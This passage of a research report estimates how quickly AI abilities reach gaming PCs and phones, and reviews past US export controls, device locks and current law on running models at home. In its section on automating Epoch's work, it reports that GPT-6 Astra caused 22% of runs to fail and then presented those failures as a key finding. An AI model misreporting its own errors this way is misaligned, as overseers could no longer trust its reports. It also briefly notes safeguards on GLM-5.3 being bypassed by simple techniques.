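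To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can run these and sell access, so competition should keep prices close to costs. On GPQA Diamond, their price fell 4.6-fold per year. Hardware costs fell by about 30% per year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43, and

4.6 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 3.2.

The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. Earlier work had found that prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to counting all the tokens a model uses, since newer models often cost less per token but use more tokens for reasoning.

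A lower price doesn't necessarily mean a smaller model. Mixture-of-experts designs, for example, make answers cheaper without reducing the memory needed. Prices fell 31-fold per year for models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. A newly reached ability may therefore get cheaper much faster than one that small models already have.

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per test. A home user with fixed hardware would miss some of that progress. Cost made much less difference on the mathematics and programming benchmarks.

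### Why the estimates disagree

Other researchers have estimated how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that it fell by a factor of about 2.8 per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports a much faster decline. Despite the title, its median estimate across ability levels was 16-fold per year. Its forecast for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

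The last column of the table converts each rate into the time it would take to shrink a trillion-weight model to 30 billion weights. For price, the conversion assumes that all savings come from using fewer weights. For training, it assumes that model size grows with the square root of training computation, because developers usually increase model size and the amount of training text together.

| Source | What falls at a fixed score | Factor per year | Time to reach 30 billion weights |
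|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Number of weights | 12 | 1.4 years |
| MIRI, median | Training computation | 16 | 2.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 | 3 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training computation | 2.8 | 6.7 years |
| Li | Number of weights, for obscure facts | About 1 | No measurable progress |

The studies also use different tests and periods. Xiao and colleagues follow the densest model at each date, which gives a faster trend than following typical models would if the leaders are pulling away. Epoch AI warns in *the least understood driver of ai progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change training estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the price-based estimate half the weight in its average because the paper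 is about efficiency in running models. The same reasoning applies to home use, although memory matters more there than price. Around threefold per year seems a reasonable guess for reasoning, but much too fast for knowledge.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of this progress may depend on very large training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing innovations from a small model one at a time. Together, the innovations tested made the model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older type of language model. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total gain to about 76 times.

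Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold in the smallest comparison but grew with training computation, and the researchers estimated it at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models. Extrapolating their results to 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million weights.

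The gains depend on how much computation goes into training. This matters less to someone who only runs a model at home, because a developer with a data center can use a great deal of computation to train a small model. It is a bigger obstacle for people who want to train their own. Even so, an RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year would perform about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, a fifth of the figure that Gundlach and colleagues use for a typical notable model of 2023. A patient hobbyist could benefit from many of the same gains, but would remain far behind companies that train on thousands of chips.

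Researchers could also overlook a method that works only at large scale, because tests on small models would make it look useless. Better algorithms for home models may therefore depend on experiments that only large companies can afford.

### Whether another algorithm could need fewer weights

All of these experiments measured existing kinds of neural network, mostly Transformers, but the amount of knowledge a model can store has a limit that applies to every algorithm. A weight stored in 8 bits can hold at most 8 bits of information, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models already held 2. A perfect method could therefore store at most four times as many random facts in the same memory. A gaming card with 32 GB of memory can hold at most 32 GB of information that can't be compressed, although it can fetch more from a drive.

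Reasoning has no known limit of this kind. If a model with 30 billion weights passes a test, 30 billion is enough to pass it, but if every model of that size fails, a better design or better training might still succeed. The densing law describes what developers have achieved and does not establish where progress must stop. A different kind of AI, such as the brain-like one Byrnes expects, might need far fewer weights than a Transformer.

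The tests also leave out learning on the job. Most consist of short questions with known answers, whereas an office worker or engineer spends months learning about particular customers, colleagues and projects. Today's models usually have fixed weights after training and store new information as text. These experiments do not measure how much extra memory a small model would need to learn on the job.

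## Benchmark records of models that run at home

Benchmark scores can show how far home models trail the frontier. If the best model for a gaming PC scores what the best data-center model scored a year ago, it is a year behind on that test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made this comparison in August 2025 and found that the best models that run on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind.

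### How Epoch measured the lag

Epoch first calculated the largest model that fits entirely in a graphics card's memory at 4 bits per weight, after reserving about 7 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software. The limits were 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which then sold for under $2,500.

It then used public rankings to pick the highest-scoring open-weight models within those limits, and plotted their scores by release date. It fitted one straight line to the best small models and another to the frontier models. The lag is the average number of months between the two lines.

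| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Votes by users comparing two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this warning, because users there ask their own questions and developers can't prepare a model for a known list of answers. But the gap on LM Arena was closing, with small models gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80.

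The study left out models that spill over into a computer's main memory. Epoch expected that including them, or compressing models more heavily, would modestly shorten the lag but reduce speed or quality.

### Gaming PCs and phones in 2026

A quicker way to date a single model is to find the first frontier model that matched or beat its score, as in the table, which uses Epoch's 2025 figures.

| Small model | Test | Score | First frontier model to match it | Lag |
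|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0, 32 billion weights (July 2025) | GPQA Diamond | 74 | o1 (December 2024) | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, 8 billion (May 2025) | GPQA Diamond | 61 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 8 months |
| Same model | MMLU-Pro | 74 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 12 months |
| Hunyuan-4B, 4 billion (August 2025) | GPQA Diamond | 61 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 11 months |
| Same model | MMLU-Pro | 52 | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 17 months |

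The models with 4 and 8 billion weights are small enough for a phone. The larger one takes up about 4.4 GB at 4 bits per weight, so an iPhone 17 Pro could hold it and produce at most 17 tokens per second. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about ten minutes. Both models are further behind on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA Diamond, and MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that the number of weights limits how many facts a model can store.

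The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a newer figure for gaming PCs. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 144.9. Epoch lists it as the hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, which would fit on an RTX 5090. Its score is between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released in February 2025, and o3 (147.3), released in April 2025. It was therefore 10 to 12 months behind these models, although its score is uncertain by several points.

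Better models that run on one graphics card have probably come out since. Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison ran on a laptop in November 2026, is a likely candidate. If one-card models still trail the frontier by 10 to 12 months, the best one in December 2026 is about as capable as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were at the frontier between December 2025 and February 2026. If phone models still trail by 8 to 17 months, the best of them match the frontier as it stood at some point between July 2025 and April 2026. Both estimates are extrapolations from older measurements.

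The index may also overstate the ability of small models. Qwen 3.5 Plus, released in the same month as Flash, has 397 billion weights, 11 times as many, but scored only 1.2 points higher. Either the extra weights add very little, or the benchmarks in the index rarely test what they add. Li's results on obscure facts suggest that the benchmarks' limited coverage is at least part of the explanation.

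### Open-weight models of any size

News reports often cite a shorter lag of three or four months, which applies to the best open-weight models of any size. Few of these models fit on a home machine.

Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date at which the best closed model was not clearly better, so a near-tie counted as catching up. The lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher.

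*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found a lag of about three months. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew daily because no better open model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

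The lag is longer for some abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks in October 2026, six to seven months behind. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

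Private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, also show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. Epoch says its four-month figure may be too low for the same reason, and because the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. The private figure is probably the better guide for someone who wants useful work from an open model.

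### The best open models have outgrown home machines

The home lag is longer than the open-weight lag mainly because the leading open models have grown much faster than the memory of gaming cards. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, Llama 2 70B, from 2023, was the first open model to approach the frontier. It would fit on two gaming cards. The table shows how many RTX 5090s some leading open models would need to hold their weights at 4 bits, not counting working memory.

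| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 35 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 203 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 671 billion | 336 GB | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 |

The leading models grew 40-fold in size between Llama 2 and Kimi K3, while the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card rose from 24 to 32 GB. A gaming PC can still run a very large model from main memory, which takes expensive server memory, or from a drive, at the very low speeds that Colibrì's users reported. Most home users have to wait until a developer fits similar abilities into a model about a hundredth of the size.

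### Is the frontier itself human-level?

A home model that matches last year's frontier models is human-level only if those models were human-level. Epoch tested this with tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Human graders marked each result against the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

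Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October 2026. They point out that Epoch would have rejected every one of those results or sent it back for revision, so the score doesn't mean the work is 65% automated. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart. Both did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

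Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's benchmark index. A high index score therefore does not guarantee acceptable work from a frontier model, or from a home model that has caught up with an older frontier model.

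Frontier models also fail most freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes a paid project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, at least as well as a professional did. The best AI completed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is newer than the models that a gaming PC probably matches in December, so a home model would be unlikely to complete more than about 6% of the projects.

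Some people think frontier models have already reached human level. When GPT-6 Astra launched, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that "Greg says AGI is here", evidently meaning Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a more careful description by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, who called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". By "jagged" he meant that it is far better at some tasks than at others. According to Mowshowitz, the model has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which very few people could do.

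The disagreement is partly about which standard to use. Epoch's employees are specialists, and a model that fails their tasks might still do the work of a typical office worker. But most office jobs also include some of the open-ended work that the models did badly, such as judging what matters or noticing that something has gone wrong. Frontier models in late 2026 seem to exceed the highest standard on some problems and fall short of the lowest on others, so they don't yet meet any of the three overall. When one does, a model running on a gaming PC could do the same about a year later, or somewhat later if home models lag further behind in real work than on benchmarks.

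### Who decides to publish the weights

These lags depend on developers publishing their models' weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, but Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max the same month without publishing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). MiniMax has promised to publish M4's weights, and such promises are now common enough that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate label for models with "weights promised, not shipped".

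Withholding one model may only delay when home users get its abilities. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters. Five months later, Qwen 3.5 Flash had the same score on Epoch's index with 35 billion parameters. Qwen3-Max's score is very uncertain, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that home users depend less on a company's flagship than on whether someone keeps publishing good small models.

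Another company can also publish a model with similar abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into software for a general release, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had similarly strong abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is broadly consistent with theirs.

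The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this interval as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar ones. It also warns that publishing a dangerous model's weights creates an irreversible risk, because nobody can recall the copies.

Few companies publish leading models, so a change of policy at some of them would matter. On Raschka's figures, if the Chinese developers had never published their models, the open-weight lag in December 2026 would have been about six months instead of three. If every developer stopped publishing, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would grow by a day every day. American politicians have proposed limits on Chinese open-weight models, but commercial decisions could have the same effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term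 future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a company that gives its model away must earn the money back another way.

### Does every ability reach home machines within a fixed time?

The one-year lag between data centers and gaming PCs in these measurements may not stay constant. The open-weight lag, which has a longer record, has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* The longest was DeepSeek V3's, in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek published R1, which Raschka places only 130 days behind, so a single release can cut the lag by more than half.

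Trends in the lag are no more reliable. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on one index to zero on that date. The title was partly a joke, and Dborin showed that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on December 3.

One could make a similar prediction from Mozilla's figures on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the work takes a person. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones and that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching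 up.

Even if open-weight models stayed a fixed time behind frontier models, models that run at home might not, because they also have to fit in a small memory. Small models have improved much less at recalling facts than at reasoning. An ability that depends on storing many obscure facts could therefore reach open-weight models in four months but never reach a model that fits on a 32 GB card, unless that model can look the facts up.

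Long tasks could be another exception. Epoch's study assumed conversations of 8,000 tokens, but a model that works for hours on a large project may need to keep hundreds of thousands in memory. For the typical 32-billion-weight model described earlier, 200,000 tokens would take up about 52 GB at 16 bits per number, more than an RTX 5090's total memory. Newer designs need less, and a model can write notes and discard the earlier text, but the work that would make an AI useful as an employee strains a home machine more than the short questions used in most of these measurements.

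## The record of past controls on personal computers and software

Even if a gaming PC could run human-level AI, a government could ban it, or manufacturers could sell only machines that won't run it. Both approaches have precedents. In the past 30 years the United States has restricted exports of fast desktop computers, encryption software and gaming cards, and companies have sold game consoles and phones that run only approved programs.

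These four well-known cases are not a representative sample, and failed controls may attract more attention than successful ones. The three American rules were also aimed at foreign buyers. Americans could legally own the computer, the encryption program and the graphics card throughout, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how well a ban on home users would work.

### The Power Mac G4 and the supercomputer threshold

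In the 1990s the United States limited exports of powerful computers because other countries could use them to design weapons or break codes. Regulators measured speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, sellers had to notify the Commerce Department of any sale to these countries of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. They needed a license to sell such a computer to a military buyer, but sales to civilians required one only above 7,000 MTOPS.

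Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on August 31, 1999. Motorola rated its 400 MHz processor at 2,469 MTOPS. According to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*, Steve Jobs announced that the government had classified the machine as a supercomputer and barred Apple from exporting it to over 50 nations. A television advertisement showed it surrounded by tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* quotes its narrator as saying that the government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon" for the first time in history.

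The advertising was misleading because the government had raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS on August 3, so an ordinary buyer in China could buy a G4 without a license. The seller only had to give notice and wait ten days for objections. Apple was also not alone, since AMD's 700 MHz Athlon processor was rated at 2,130 MTOPS. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* says that the law also covered civilian goods that could help a foreign military, and that the G4 was never classified as a weapon.

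The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), published four weeks before the G4's launch, raised the limit for notices and military licenses from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, effective January 23, 2000. The G4 was over the limit for less than five months. The bureau explained that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were so widely available that they had become "uncontrollable". But GAO noted that the president's report to Congress acknowledged that such machines had important military uses, including aircraft design and antisubmarine warfare.

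The limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, according to the Federal Register (2000), and to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that it had risen nearly a thousandfold in eight years, which means it doubled about every ten months. An RTX 4090 performs roughly 400 times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit, although the two measures are not identical.

The government raised the limit at least once when ordinary products did not require it. The government justified the 2002 limit by predicting that ten companies would soon sell computers that fast, but GAO found that only one did. Computer makers had pressed for higher limits, and officials largely relied on what the industry told them.

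Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking several together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from unrestricted parts, when the limit was 28,000. But officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said such clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match a single high-performance computer. Home AI has the same weakness, because several gaming cards can hold a large model but exchange data more slowly than the chips in a data-center server.

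### Encryption software and code as speech

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software with encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, or about a trillion possible values. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

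Faster computers undermined this limit too, by making the permitted products insecure. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the encryption on a message from the 40-bit browser in eight days using about 120 workstations. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

People outside the United States could still get strong encryption from Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that Philip Zimmermann wrote in 1991 and someone soon posted on the internet. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that measures to keep PGP inside the country had proved ineffective, including those the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took when it distributed a later version. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for illegal export but closed the case in January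 1996 without charging anyone. Critics objected that anyone could legally ship the same code abroad on paper, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. In 1997 PGP's supporters did this with a new version, and volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to recreate the program.

The distinction between paper and disk also mattered in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four pages. The State Department told him that it was a munition and that he needed a license. He sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favor by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, explained the majority's reasoning:

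1. Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, and cryptographers use it to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, therefore covers it.
2. Requiring a license before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.
3. This licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no appeal to a court, so it was unconstitutional.

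In September 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Before that happened, the government loosened the rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to most private buyers after a one-time review. Source code that was publicly available without license fees no longer required an export license, as the law firm Reed Smith (2000) explained to its clients. The case went back to a lower court, which dismissed it in 2003. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the judge relied on the government's promises not to enforce several parts of the rules and never decided whether the new rules were constitutional.

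A second appeals court reached a more lasting decision in April 2000. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code even though it controls a machine, but that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it. He sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

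It is unclear how far these rulings would protect someone who publishes a model's weights. Fletcher's argument depends on people being able to read source code, and she left open whether it applied to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. Nobody can read 27 billion weights and understand the ideas in them, so in this respect weights are more like object code. But researchers exchange weights to study how models work, and both courts rejected the view that code loses all protection if it has a practical function.

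Model weights are also too large for the paper loophole. A 27-billion-weight model would fill 9 million pages at 4 bits per weight and 3,000 characters per page. But a 100-megabit home connection can download it in about 18 minutes.

### Gaming cards for China

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules enough to cover a gaming card, the RTX 4090. The rules score each chip by its

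total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

The RTX 4090 performs 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 5,285. A gaming card needed to score below 4,800 to escape the restriction. Nvidia responded by making versions for China that scored just under that limit. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the speed formula for one user to a 32-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight.

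| Card | Score | Memory | GB read per second | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 | 63 |
| RTX 4090 D, for China (2023) | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1,008 | 63 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,800 | 110 |
| RTX 5090 D, for China (2025) | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,800 | 110 |
| RTX 5090 D V2, for China (2025) | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 | 84 |

The first two Chinese versions were slower at arithmetic but had the same memory as the originals. They could generate text just as fast for one person running a model at home, though they were slower at training and at reading long prompts. In April 2025 the US government also began to restrict chips by memory bandwidth, which affects home use much more directly than the limit on arithmetic. The bandwidth limit is reportedly 1,400 GB per second, and the RTX 5090 D V2, which Nvidia released that August, is just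 below it.

Chinese buyers can also get the original cards from smugglers. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found middlemen in China connecting buyers with suppliers, and repair shops salvaging parts from broken cards. Chinese workshops have also sold RTX 4090s with their memory doubled to 48 GB, which makes them better for running large models than the version Nvidia sells to Americans. Connor's *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme* (2026) reported in October 2026 that US prosecutors had accused the head of a California technology company of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China.

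Total sales are probably much larger. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an investigation that put Chinese purchases in the billions of dollars, mostly for data-center chips. Nobody knows how many gaming cards get through, because the clearest records come from smugglers who were caught.

The restrictions have probably made the hardware more expensive. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in June that black-market prices for Nvidia's newest chips in China had reached about twice their original level. But the memory shortage contributed to high prices everywhere. In the United States, where anyone may buy an RTX 5090, the card's price has risen about two and a half times since launch. A Chinese company may accept a doubled price more easily than a person buying one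 card for home use.

These controls were still in force in late 2026, and the government was adding to them. Nvidia had cut its list of authorized customers in Asia and sent inspectors to check that buyers were genuine (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). In October, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials still saw gaps in the company's checks. In November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against foreign use of advanced American computing. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) said the rule could expose data-center companies to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Such a rule is aimed at people who rent computing power, so it would not affect someone who runs a model on a card at home.

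### Consoles and phones that run only approved programs

Game consoles and iPhones limit which programs their owners can run, however fast the hardware is. The maker signs each approved program with a secret key, and the device stores a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. At startup, code built permanently into the chip checks the operating system's signature. The operating system then runs only programs with valid signatures.

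Companies introduced these checks mainly to prevent piracy, improve security and control sales, and generally no law required them. Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in 2006, originally let owners install Linux, a free operating system, and run their own software on it. The US Air Force built a supercomputer from more than 1,700 of the consoles. In April 2010 Sony removed the Linux option through a software update. Owners who refused the update could no longer play online.

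That December a group of hackers showed that Sony had made a mistake in its signatures. Each signature contains two numbers, r and s. To create it, Sony needed a random number k, its secret key d and a number z calculated from the program. Leaving out a technical detail about remainders, the formula is

s = (z + rd) / k.

Sony should have picked a new k each time but always used the same one. With two signed programs, anyone could subtract one equation from the other and calculate

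k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂), and then d = (s₁k − z₁) / r.

With the secret key, hackers could sign any program. Sony sued George Hotz, who had published one of the console's main keys, and they settled in 2011. Sony changed its keys in later software but could not fully repair consoles it had already sold.

Other locked devices have had similar flaws. In 2018 researchers revealed one in the permanent startup code of Nintendo's Switch, which Nintendo could fix only in newly made consoles. In 2019 a similar flaw came to light in iPhones from the 4S to the X. But for about ten years after Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, no one published a way for ordinary owners to run pirated games on it. Microsoft let owners run homemade software in a separate developer mode, which gave skilled hobbyists less reason to attack the console.

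In 2021 Nvidia designed a gaming card, the RTX 3060, to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. The card, its built-in software and its driver (the program that connects it to the computer) checked one another to stop users from removing the limit. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had software that removed the limit on most of the affected cards.

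The law has both supported and weakened such locks. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, generally prohibits breaking locks that protect copyrighted works. Since 2010 the government has exempted people who unlock their phones to install other software. The European Union has gone further and required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, though Apple still checks the apps.

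These devices check programs but not the data the programs use, which is an important gap for AI. Several approved iPhone apps can download and run open-weight models that Apple has never reviewed. A lock on AI would also need to recognize the weights or the type of computation, which is the aim of some proposals for signed code on AI chips.

### When thresholds and locks hold

Ordinary desktop computers passed the 2,000-MTOPS limit after about three and a half years. From the start, the 4,800 limit covered the RTX 4090, a popular gaming card that had already been on sale for a year. Cheaper cards will probably reach it too. Nvidia's second-best gaming card scored about 3,120 in 2022 (the RTX 4080) and 3,600 in early 2025 (the RTX 5080), an increase of about 15%. Two more such increases at the same pace would bring its successor to 4,800 in about 2029.

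A control can remain in place even when an ordinary product exceeds its limit. In 1999 the U.S. government raised the limit, but in 2023 it set one that a gaming card already exceeded. It was more worried about Chinese AI than about lost sales, and Nvidia could keep selling slightly slower cards. A fixed threshold can therefore last as long as a government is willing to restrict common products, but it becomes harder to maintain as more of them exceed it.

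A 1998 study cited by GAO listed features that make computers hard to monitor, including small size, low price, large numbers in use, many sellers and little need for support from the manufacturer. Gaming PCs have most of these features. Data-center servers have fewer, yet smugglers still moved billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips.

Controls have still worked better on chips than on files. Every smuggled card has to come from a factory and cross a border, and one company can refuse to supply a suspicious dealer. Only one person had to post PGP, and after that each copy cost almost nothing. Encryption controls worked mainly on companies such as Netscape, which wanted to sell their products legally.

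A model's weights are much harder to create than PGP was. Before the weights were published, a government could deal with the few developers able to train a leading model, much as it deals with Nvidia, but after that it would have the same problem controlling copies as it had with PGP.

Code signing can make a copied file useless, but only on devices built to check signatures. Sony could remove Linux from consoles it had already sold because owners who wanted to keep playing online had to install its update. Someone with an ordinary PC and a downloaded model can disconnect from the internet, refuse every update and keep running the model.

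## What current law says about running AI at home

As of December 2026, a private person in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom or China can generally legally download an open-weight model and run it at home, however capable it is. The clearest exception is in the United Kingdom, where it is an offence to possess AI tools made to produce child sexual abuse images. Most AI law applies to the companies that develop models, sell them or offer them as online services. It affects home users indirectly, by changing which weights those companies publish.

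| Place | Running an open-weight model privately | Who has the main legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Exempt from the AI Act's duties on users | Developers, sellers and professional users |
| US | No general federal or state ban | Developers of the largest models, under state laws |
| UK | Legal, except for tools made to produce child abuse images | Online platforms, under a general internet safety law |
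| China | No general ban | Companies that offer AI services to the public |

Fraud, hacking and other crimes remain illegal in all four places, whether or not the criminal uses AI.

### Private use under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on users of AI systems, whom it calls "deployers". Article 3 excludes from that definition anyone using an AI system for "a personal non-professional activity" (SpringLex, 2024). Article 2 repeats the exemption for people whose use is purely personal (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). A student who runs a model at home to help with her studies therefore has no duties under the Act, regardless of the model's size.

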